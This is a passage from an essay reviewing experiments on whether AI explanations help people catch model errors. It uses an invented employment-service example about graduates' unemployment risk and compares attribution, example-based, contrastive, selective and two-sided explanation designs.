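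Even a correct objection can be a poor guide to individual decisions. Suppose a model rates 100 graduates as high-risk, and 75 of them stay unemployed for a year or more. For 40 of the 100, the explanation lists their degree as a risk factor, which is false. The model is wrong about 16 of these 40 graduates and 9 of the other 60.

| What the counselor does | Errors corrected | Right ratings spoiled | Final accuracy |
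|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every rating | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Lowers all 40 ratings that cite the degree | 16 | 24 | 67% |
| Lowers only the 12 that would not be high without the degree's share | 9 | 3 | 81% |

The false relation makes errors much more common (40% compared with 15%), but most of the 40 ratings are still right because other features support them. The counselor does better by asking whether the degree changed the rating. If the explanation gives each feature a share and the shares add up to the prediction, the counselor can check this by subtracting the degree's share, although the result only approximates what a repaired model would predict.

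### Do people judge the reason or the conclusion?

Chen, Feng and colleagues ran an experiment in which 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age and education. The researchers invented the model's predictions and explanations. For 106 participants, they replaced the feature names with "A" and "B", so these people could hardly use what they knew about incomes. This group agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who saw the real names.

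The researchers call this overreliance, but by their own theory, people without relevant knowledge can do no better than follow the model. The profiles were invented, so the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy.

The results are more informative for the subgroup of seventy people who said beforehand that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. The table shows how often they agreed with the model about a young person with a master's degree or an older person who left school early. Each figure combines the two cases.

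| Model's prediction | Main reason shown | Agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Education | 90.7% |
| High income | Young age | 83.6% |
| Low income | Young age | 25.0% |
| Low income | Education | 22.1% |

The last row is like the dispute over degrees because the model treats a high level of education as a reason to expect a bad outcome. Few people agreed with the prediction, and hardly more agreed when it came with a reason that made sense to them, a difference of four decisions out of 140. When people expected the prediction, an odd reason lowered agreement by about seven points, which was statistically significant. Changing the prediction itself changed agreement by around 60 points.

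People therefore reacted mainly to the prediction. They accepted 84% of the predictions that matched their expectations, even when the reason contradicted both of their stated beliefs. A counselor who already expects a graduate to struggle could easily overlook a false relation in the explanation.

### Three reasons for overriding a model

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they decided whether to follow a model. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half judged which of five professions an online biography described. Each person decided 16 cases alone, then decided them again with the model's predictions and explanations.

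For eight of the cases, the explanation was a LIME feature attribution. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right about 62.5% of them. The paper's counts of individual decisions give these accuracies:

| | Alone | With attributions | With examples |
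|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all cases | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Income, model right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, model wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Biographies, all cases | 60% | 64% | 71% |
| Biographies, model right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Biographies, model wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

When the model was right, participants did better with either kind of explanation than they had alone. When it was wrong, those who saw attributions did much worse than they had alone, and those who saw examples did about as well as they had alone. People and the model together outperformed both people alone and the model alone only when the explanations were examples.

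Participants overrode the model for three kinds of reasons. Some already had a strong view of the outcome, like the person who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a contrary prediction. Some disagreed with what the explanation implied about a feature. Others noticed signs that the model was unreliable for cases like the one they were judging.

A disputed degree would give a counselor the second kind of reason, a disagreement about a feature. Such disagreements did not work well when the explanations were attributions. In ten of the biography decisions, participants gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one, and in four of those ten they did so even though they disagreed with the explanation.

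Disagreeing with an explanation could also mislead people when the model was right. When participants had answered correctly on their own and then saw a correct prediction with an attribution, they switched to a wrong answer in 6 of 95 decisions, mainly because they objected to part of the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. They made no such switches in 88 decisions where the explanation used examples.

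Most of the advantage of examples came from 23 decisions in which participants saw that the model had been wrong about both of the similar cases. The model was also wrong about the current case in all 23, and participants got 20 of them right. In the other 55 decisions where participants had examples and the model was wrong, they got only 14 right (25%), hardly better than the 21% they got right with attributions.

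This fits the theory Chen, Feng and colleagues had proposed. The true answer for a similar case is information about the world, which an attribution doesn't contain. Participants also had to think about how similar the cases were, since copying the true answers of the most similar cases would have been only about 60% accurate. Chen, Liao and colleagues use the same point to explain why Wang and Yin found no benefit from examples in an earlier experiment. Those examples included only cases the model had got right, so they couldn't help participants notice when the model was wrong.

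The study is too small to settle the question. Each task had 13 participants, who saw three wrong predictions with each kind of explanation. The researchers recruited them through Twitter and a large technology company, and 73% had graduate degrees. While 42% called themselves experts in machine learning, none were experts on the tasks. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than usual.

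No one saw predictions without explanations, either. The drop from 41% to 18% therefore shows the combined effect of a wrong prediction and an attribution, and a wrong prediction alone might have misled people just as much. The comparison between attributions and examples doesn't have this problem. Participants did not notice much difference between the two. Eleven preferred attributions, though seven of them had done better with examples, and ten preferred examples.

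### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. Its main example is a maze. If a model says that there is a way through, a person can't check this without solving the maze. If the model also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. This check can confirm the model's answer but can't refute it, because even if the drawn path crosses a wall, there may be another way through.

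Something similar happens in groups of people. Fok and Weld cite research on problems, such as math puzzles, that a group can solve if just one member has the right answer and can show the others that it is right.

A feature attribution seldom shows whether an answer is right. When the model is wrong for a believable reason, the reader sees nothing amiss. The model can also be right despite a bad reason, and a reader who spots that reason may reject a correct answer, as the counselor did with 24 ratings in the invented example. Even readers who avoid this mistake have to work out the answer themselves.

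Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They credit explanations with helping people and the model together outperform either alone in only five of these tasks, including solving mazes and answering trivia questions. They judge that the explanations in all five let people check the answer. In three other tasks, people and the model together also outperformed either alone, but they did so even when people saw only the model's predictions and confidence scores.

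This evidence is weaker than it looks. "Verifying" an answer means finding out whether it is correct, so it is almost true by definition that explanations help people who can use them to verify answers. Fok and Weld concede that their theory may seem self-evident. They also decided for themselves which explanations in published experiments counted as verifiable. The examples in the think-aloud study are hard to classify because two wrong predictions about other people led participants to the right answer, even though participants could not use them to verify anything about the person being judged. Fok and Weld accept that strong signs of unreliability can sometimes be enough without verification.

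They do identify a problem with disputed features. No display can verify that a candidate will still be out of work in a year, because that depends on future events. At most, a display can give the counselor a reason to doubt the rating.

### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking a model's answer against what they would gain by catching an error. By this account, people follow the model when checking doesn't seem worthwhile, and explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier. The researchers suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient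 in a photo is hardly easier than estimating the calories in the whole meal.

One study tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit, and its accuracy was usually about 80%. Some participants also saw its path highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path had no detectable effect on how often people followed wrong answers. In large mazes, which took much more effort to solve, it made people follow wrong answers less often. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following them on a large maze is tedious. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong answer.

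The researchers also paid 114 people a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents. If an AI is wrong about one maze in five, following it blindly costs an average of 0.2 cents in bonuses per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one.

These results show that overreliance is not inevitable, but mazes are unusually favorable to explanations. A path through a wall is a certain sign of a bad explanation, and anyone can recognize it. An unexpected plus sign next to a degree could come from a false relation, or from a true one that the counselor doesn't know about. To find out more, a counselor could try several checks:

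| Question | How to check | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Does the candidate really have a degree? | Ask, or look in the file | A moment |
| Would the rating change without the degree's share? | Subtract the share and compare the result with the cutoff | A minute, if the display gives the numbers |
| Do graduates here really do worse than others of the same age? | Compare the outcomes of past candidates | Days or weeks of an analyst's time |
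| Will this candidate stay unemployed? | Wait | A year, which is too late |

The first two checks are easy but can't show whether the relation is true. The third can show whether it holds as a prediction, but it takes far more work than one better decision is worth to a counselor. If people weigh effort against benefit, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest, most counselors will see the odd sign and decide whether to trust the model or themselves without checking it. The comparison would be worthwhile for the service as a whole, because the answer applies to every graduate who registers.

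The maze experiments also didn't test right answers supported by bad reasons, because the AI's path was always legal when its answer was right. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations that can be wrong even when the answer is right. Its 136 participants identified birds in pictures, first alone and then with an AI's advice and explanation. Incorrect explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it.

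### Do people notice flaws that they aren't looking for?

A counselor with a firm belief about degrees knows where to look for a mistake. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the reader has no such suspicion. They deliberately trained flawed image classifiers. In one set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every picture of a child who had not reached puberty, so a model could identify this group by the tag alone. They counted a model as flawed if adding the tag to other pictures made it switch its answer to "pre-puberty" for more than 85% of them. Other flawed models relied on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

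The researchers then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, scoring a perfect match as 1. For pictures with a tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the flawed hand X-ray model. Someone who suspected that the model relied on the tag could therefore have used the maps to confirm it.

But the same methods scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on a sound model that ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model relied on it. The researchers concluded that the maps for pictures without a tag did not clearly show that the flawed model had a problem. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on the blurred background.

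Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. They warned some of them about possible flaws. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
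|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People leaned toward rejecting the flawed model only when they had both a warning and concept scores. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on an idea that someone has specified in advance, such as stripes, so using them also requires someone to suspect a particular problem first. People who saw the maps rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, with or without a warning. But their median rating of the flawed model was 3, which means they were undecided, and an undecided reviewer might well approve the model.

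*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods on this task and argues, more hopefully, that some may be able to reveal unknown flaws. Its scores rate the methods themselves, and a method could produce different explanations for sound and flawed models without a reader noticing anything suspicious.

The planted flaws were errors of relevance, since a hospital tag has nothing to do with a child's age. These should be easier to recognize than errors of mechanism, where a relevant feature has the wrong direction of effect. To spot a false relation between degrees and unemployment, a reader needs to see its sign and have a correct belief about what the sign should be. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule had such a belief. At an employment office, counselors might miss a false relation involving region or a subsidy because nobody has a firm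 view about it. They might also miss one that matches a mistake they share.

### What do the combined results show?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine accuracy, error rates and other measures, it converts each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

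| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with an AI's help than alone, but on average the two together did worse than whichever was more accurate alone. Results did not differ significantly between experiments that included explanations and those that didn't.

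The last two rows suggest why knowledge of the task matters. In one of the pooled studies, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own judgment.

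The finding about explanations is harder to apply to a conflict over one feature, because the researchers compared experiments with and without explanations regardless of whether participants' beliefs were right, wrong or absent. Explanations could have helped people with correct beliefs and harmed others, leaving an average near zero. The researchers estimated that about 98% of the variation in how well people and AI did together, compared with the better of the two alone, reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance.

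More recent work has found similar results. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) pooled studies of classification tasks and found that people did better with AI support that included explanations, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The estimated effect of the explanations depended partly on the studies' risk of bias and hardly at all on the type of explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 4,589 participants and compares decisions made with explained AI advice to unaided ones. That comparison alone can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of the prediction it comes with.

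Examples did much better than attributions in the think-aloud study because they showed people the true answers for similar cases that the model had got wrong. Many example-based explanations don't include those answers, so the study need not contradict the result about types.

Averages can also hide large benefits. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that in a manufacturing task, explanations cut the median error rate to about a fifth of what it was with unexplained AI advice. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* (2025), domain experts could do each prediction task themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. This benefit did not require them to find errors in individual predictions.

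The average effect may be weak partly because people in these experiments have little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to Vaccaro and colleagues, calls for experiments that build in learning and test its effects. In the maze and think-aloud experiments, participants received feedback only during practice, so they could not learn during the main trials how often odd-looking explanations came with wrong answers.

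Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest giving readers that information directly, for example by telling them that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. In the invented example of 100 graduates, high ratings that cite the degree would be right 60% of the time. A counselor who knew this would have good reason to check those ratings more carefully but still keep most of them.

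## Which designs make a disagreement useful?

At the employment service, counselors saw the same panel whether or not they agreed with the model about degrees. Some newer designs consider what people are likely to think about a case, but they handle disagreements very differently.

### Explaining a likely mistake

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) describe software that predicts the mistake a person is likely to make and explains why the model's answer is better. They tested it on 628 people who were asked to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants given the contrastive explanation read that many people would choose resistance training for her,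 that the AI suggested pilates, and that pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favor of pilates, including its low intensity.

The software uses two sets of weights for how much intensity, goals and preferences matter. The researchers estimated one set from an exercise expert's choices and the other from laypeople's. The exercise that scores highest on the laypeople's weights, leaving out the AI's choice, becomes the likely mistake. The software then compares the two exercises using the expert's weights:

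difference = w_expert ∘ g(character, AI's choice) − w_expert ∘ g(character, likely mistake)

Here g lists how well an exercise suits the character on each dimension, and ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Positive entries favor the AI's choice, and negative ones favor the likely mistake. Entries of zero drop out, which keeps the explanation short. The language model GPT-4 turns the rest into sentences.

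Participants chose exercises for five characters alone, 14 with help and five more alone. The researchers adjusted these results for how well people did at the start:

| | Right during the middle 14 | Right alone afterward |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 57% | 43% |

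Explanations that drew a contrast with a predicted mistake taught people significantly more than ordinary explanations did, and accuracy during the assisted stage was about the same. The gain was eight percentage points, less than half a question out of five, and the researchers measured it only minutes later. When the contrast was with a randomly chosen exercise, accuracy afterward was 41%, so predicting the mistake well may matter, but the difference between the two kinds of contrast was only marginally significant. People whose own answers the software criticized felt less competent and less free to choose.

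The design did not help people catch the AI's errors. People followed 58% of its wrong suggestions, whichever of the two explanations they saw. In those cases, the AI recommended the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose by mistake, and the software contrasted it with another common wrong answer.

This design looks promising for a counselor who is wrong about degrees, but it would need some changes. It compares two options using weights assumed to be correct, and the dispute here is about the weights. The service would have to use ratings that counselors made without the model to estimate how they weigh a degree, then show the gap between their weight and the model's. If the model adds five points to the risk for a degree and counselors subtract five, the gap is ten points. If the model is wrong, a clear explanation of that gap could lead counselors to give up a correct belief.

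### Graying out what people find irrelevant

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, played down the parts of an explanation that people would consider irrelevant. Their participants judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model trained on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. LIME picked the ten words that mattered most to each prediction, and the screen highlighted them in blue for positive and red for negative. In one positive review, the red words included "this" and "to".

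To find out what people consider relevant, the researchers had participants in a first study critique the highlighted words in ten reviews. They trained a small second model on these critiques and used it to gray out words that people would probably reject. In a second study, new participants judged 20 reviews each, and the main model was wrong on half. These are the results for people who saw randomly drawn reviews:

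| | Original explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Followed the model when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The last row follows from the other two. People rejected more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones, which few of the explanations discussed so far achieved. Lai and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that when the model was wrong, graying out words raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the true answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. The critiques added knowledge of English that LIME does not use.

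The result needs to be replicated because the benefit rests on a single comparison between groups of about 40 people. When everyone judged the same 20 reviews, selective explanations did not improve accuracy in either study, and the trend was slightly negative. The researchers attribute this to the choice of reviews, since two of the reviews accounted for most of the mistakes in the first study.

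Software that grays out whatever people consider irrelevant can hide the conflicts that would correct their mistakes. People are right that the word "this" is irrelevant to judging a movie, so hiding it does no harm. But in the fake hotel reviews, readers would also have dismissed "Chicago", which may have been a real clue.

People who critique explanations confuse relevance with direction. Lai and colleagues noticed that participants often called a word unimportant when it pointed the opposite way from the review as a whole, even if its color showed this correctly. Likewise, counselors who consider education relevant but think a degree lowers risk might reject the row "degree: raises risk", and the software would learn to gray it out.

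The same paper suggests a different goal, abnormality, for people looking for a model's faults or trying to learn something new. The software would emphasize features that people find surprising, so the degree would stand out more. Neither study tested this. The results from the job centers suggest that emphasizing surprising features could do harm unless the display also helps people interpret them.

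Selection also made the task feel more mentally demanding to participants who supplied their own critiques. Using other people's critiques avoided this, but then participants no longer rated the AI as more useful.

### Estimating who is likelier to be right

A service could also leave the disputed feature alone and estimate whose judgment is better in cases like the current one. For *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023), the researchers built software that does this in four steps. A person first decides 20 cases alone. The software infers if-then rules from those decisions, and the person edits the rules. For each new case, the software finds the ten most similar past cases with known outcomes and applies the person's rules to them. Finally, it estimates how likely the person is to be right:

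likelihood = (1/10) × Σ [wᵢ × rightᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × 0.5], where wᵢ = 2 / (2 + dᵢ)

The term rightᵢ is 1 if the rules give the true answer for past case i and 0 if they don't, and dᵢ is how much that case differs from the new one. Suppose dᵢ is 2 for all ten past cases, so each weight is 0.5, and the rules are right about eight of them. The estimate is (8 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.65. This is lower than the rules' 80% accuracy on the past cases because those cases are only moderately similar to the new one, which pulls the estimate toward 0.5. If the model's confidence is 0.60, the software favors the person.

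Ma and colleagues tested three ways of using this estimate. The 289 participants guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the model was right about 70% of the 20 test cases.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Recommendation and the model's confidence | 72.0% |
| Recommendation and both likelihoods | 75.8% |
| Recommendation only after a first answer, if the person was likelier to be right | 76.7% |
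| No recommendation, only a LIME explanation, if the person was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Only the display that sometimes required people to give a first answer was significantly better than showing the model's confidence. It was better by 4.7 percentage points, or about one extra right answer in 20. The improvement came from cases where the model was wrong, and people did not become noticeably worse at following the model when it was right.

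The estimates were rough. In a smaller test with 30 people, the edited rules predicted 80.7% of later decisions. In cases where only the person or the model was right, the software picked the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% when it used the model's confidence alone. Of the 59 participants who saw both likelihoods, 14 doubted the estimate and 15 ignored it. One wrote, "It was just a guess." Hiding the recommendation also meant that people sometimes missed correct advice.

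A counselor at an employment service who always expects graduates to find work would get a low estimate from the model for the kinds of graduates who usually haven't found it. The counselor would learn whether to follow the model's estimate or their own belief in this case, but not what was wrong with the belief.

The method also works only if past outcomes are a good guide to the decision. A doctor's rule that asthma raises the risk would often have failed on the pneumonia records, because intensive care had saved so many of the patients with asthma. The software would have recommended trusting the model in just the cases where that was dangerous.

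### Letting people test the model

Other designs let people investigate a prediction themselves. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes two tools for doctors who check a model's classifications of heartbeats. One shows the 50 most similar heartbeats from the training data, with their true classes. The other is an editor that lets doctors stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the heartbeat and see how the output changes.

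Eleven physicians and three medical students tried these tools and a display that highlighted important parts of the heartbeat with LIME. Each display came with 12 heartbeats, and the model was wrong about four of them:

| Agreed with the model | LIME | Similar heartbeats | Similar heartbeats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| When it was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

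With LIME, half the participants leaned toward the right answer but then convinced themselves that a wrong prediction was correct. Similar cases gave participants something to compare, much as examples with known outcomes helped people in the think-aloud study. One participant saw that the patient's heartbeat lacked a feature of the normal heartbeats on the screen, and rejected the model's prediction of "normal". But participants who stopped agreeing with a wrong prediction often wanted more information instead of finding the right answer.

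The editor did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions any further, and an example from the study shows how it can mislead. One participant thought that narrowness was a sign of a ventricular beat, which starts in the heart's lower chambers. Stretching the beat made the model's output more normal, as the participant had predicted, and this increased the participant's confidence in the model. But another participant said that ventricular beats should be broad, which is the usual textbook description.

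Because abnormal heartbeats were scarce in the training data, participants' edits that should have produced one sometimes made the model's output more normal instead. Participants sensibly relied on the model less in these cases, but they did not guess the cause. The medical students often couldn't think of anything to test.

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, let people change which parts of a picture a bird classifier used. The software divides each picture into a grid of 49 squares. In one example, the classifier mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it used only the bird's body, but identified it correctly when a user added the beak. The study's 18 participants, most of them graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original answer. They were right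 73.57% of the time when they could change which parts it used and 72.68% when they couldn't, a difference that was not significant.

What happened after steering influenced how people judged a wrong answer:

| Classifier's original answer was wrong, and after steering it | Users correctly rejected the original |
|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Changed, but only to other wrong answers | 62.11% |
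| Eventually became right | 65.43% |

Users found it harder to reject a wrong answer when steering did not change it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that users became more confident in such answers. They also point out that steering could do little to help here because the birds were usually clear and well centered.

A counselor might likewise remove the degree from a candidate's record, see that the rating stays high, and wrongly take this as evidence that the rating is accurate.

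### Arguing for and against

People may be harder to persuade if they also see the case against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 125 high school graduates judged a language model's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Most could not solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, with one of five kinds of support. The "reasoning trace" in the table is the text the model generated before its answer.

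| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. With two-sided arguments, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, since people shown the reasoning trace were just as accurate.

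Two measures from signal detection theory, which Benk and Miller (2026) apply to AI advice in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, make the difference clearer:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here H is the share of right answers a person accepts and F is the share of wrong ones. Z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling the two apart, and a lower c means that they accept answers on less evidence. The figures in the table give these values:

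| Shown with the answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Arguments for the answer | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Both the two-sided arguments and the trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The trace also made people easier to convince, while the two-sided arguments didn't change how much evidence they needed.

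With only 25 people in each group, these values are imprecise. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided as with two-sided arguments (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70). The drop in accepted wrong answers from 54.2% with no explanation to 46.9% with two-sided arguments could be due to chance. When people said they already knew how to solve a problem, they were right 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% of the time with two-sided arguments. Probably few answers fell into this category, but it most resembles an experienced counselor's situation.

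The arguments against were also fairly generic. For one problem, they were just a list of slips that someone might make in the calculation, with no evidence that the model had made any of them. A useful argument about degrees would have to be more specific.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical design presents the evidence for and against each option and leaves out the model's answer. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this with skin cancer images, for each diagnosis a doctor wants to consider.

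In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. The AI's recommendations were right 70% of the time. People lowered their standard of evidence by 0.19 when they got a recommendation alone and by 0.34 when it came with an explanation. People who explored evidence without a recommendation kept about the same standard as people with no AI. Knowing more about the task did not prevent the shift.

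The groups did not differ detectably in accuracy, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Someone with a d′ of 1 whose c falls from 0.50 to 0.16 will find 63% of the themes that are present instead of 50%, but will also report 25% of those that are absent instead of 16%. If half the themes are present, accuracy rises only from 67% to 69%. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it is harmful only if false alarms are worse than misses. Avoiding the shift took more time, with decisions averaging 48.5 seconds without recommendations and 28.9 seconds with recommendations alone.

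People also have to engage with the evidence. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), people estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group could press buttons to see SHAP values as arguments for and against, with no recommendation. Their estimates were not significantly better, and they engaged with the evidence only superficially. Kornowicz contrasts this with an experiment by Le and colleagues, in which a similar design improved judgments of house prices without slowing people down. The display in Le's experiment showed some evidence from the start, and each person judged 12 houses. The four estimates per person in Kornowicz's study may have been too few to detect a benefit.

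### A redesigned display for the degree

The proposed display below combines several of these ideas, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It uses the invented records of 2,000 job seekers in which graduates did better overall but worse than non-graduates of the same age. An older graduate has just registered, and the model predicts a risk of 50%. Suppose the service now rates any risk of 48% or more as high, so the degree decides the rating.

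| Part | Text on the screen | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| The disagreement | The model's rating is high. Many counselors would choose medium because they expect a degree to help. | Partly. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise task, a similar contrast improved later unaided choices but did not reduce overreliance. |
| Why it matters here | Without the degree, the predicted risk would be 45% and the rating medium. | No |
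| Why the model may be right | It compares older graduates with other older people. Graduates do better overall because more of them are young. | Partly. Palod and colleagues tested two-sided arguments on exam problems. |
| Why the model may be wrong | The difference may be chance, or non-graduates may have had more help from the service. | Partly, in the same study |
| Past cases | Of 200 older graduates, 100 stayed unemployed. Of 800 older non-graduates, 360 did. | Partly. Doctors benefited from seeing individual similar heartbeats, but nobody tested counts. |
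| What would decide it | Outcomes for about 19,000 more registrants, and records of the help each person received. | No |
| Your reason | If you change the rating, mark whether the degree was the reason. | No. Wan and colleagues proposed that information should also flow from counselors to the model. |

The figure of 19,000 comes from the margin of error. Among older people, graduates did worse by five percentage points, with a standard error of

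√(0.50 × 0.50 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 800) ≈ 0.039

The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from three points in the graduates' favor to 13 points against them. Estimating it to within 2.5 points would require about 1,900 older graduates, and only one registrant in ten is an older graduate. Even then, the service would need the records of help to judge whether unequal treatment caused the difference.

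The counselor can't wait for any of this, but the display would show that the rating is a close call and that the evidence about degrees is weak, so what they learn in the interview could reasonably decide it. For a candidate with a predicted risk of 65%, the degree would not change the rating, and the display could show just that in one line. The counselor could then save their effort for cases where the disagreement matters.

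The proposal leaves out two of the ideas above. It doesn't estimate whether the counselor or the model is more likely to be right, because unequal help in the past could distort that estimate, as intensive care would have for patients with asthma. It also predicts the counselor's view instead of asking for it, because criticizing people's own answers in the exercise task made them feel less competent and didn't teach them any more.

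The new display's most obvious risk is that it devotes more text to the degree than to age, which matters far more to this candidate's prediction. If Wan and colleagues are right about attention, that could make decisions worse. The effect of the first line is also uncertain. In the exercise task, the answer that "many people" would choose was always wrong, and participants may have learned to avoid it, but at the employment service it would sometimes be right. A trial could randomly assign each registration to the old panel, the new display or no explanation, and have counselors rate some graduates without the model before and after.
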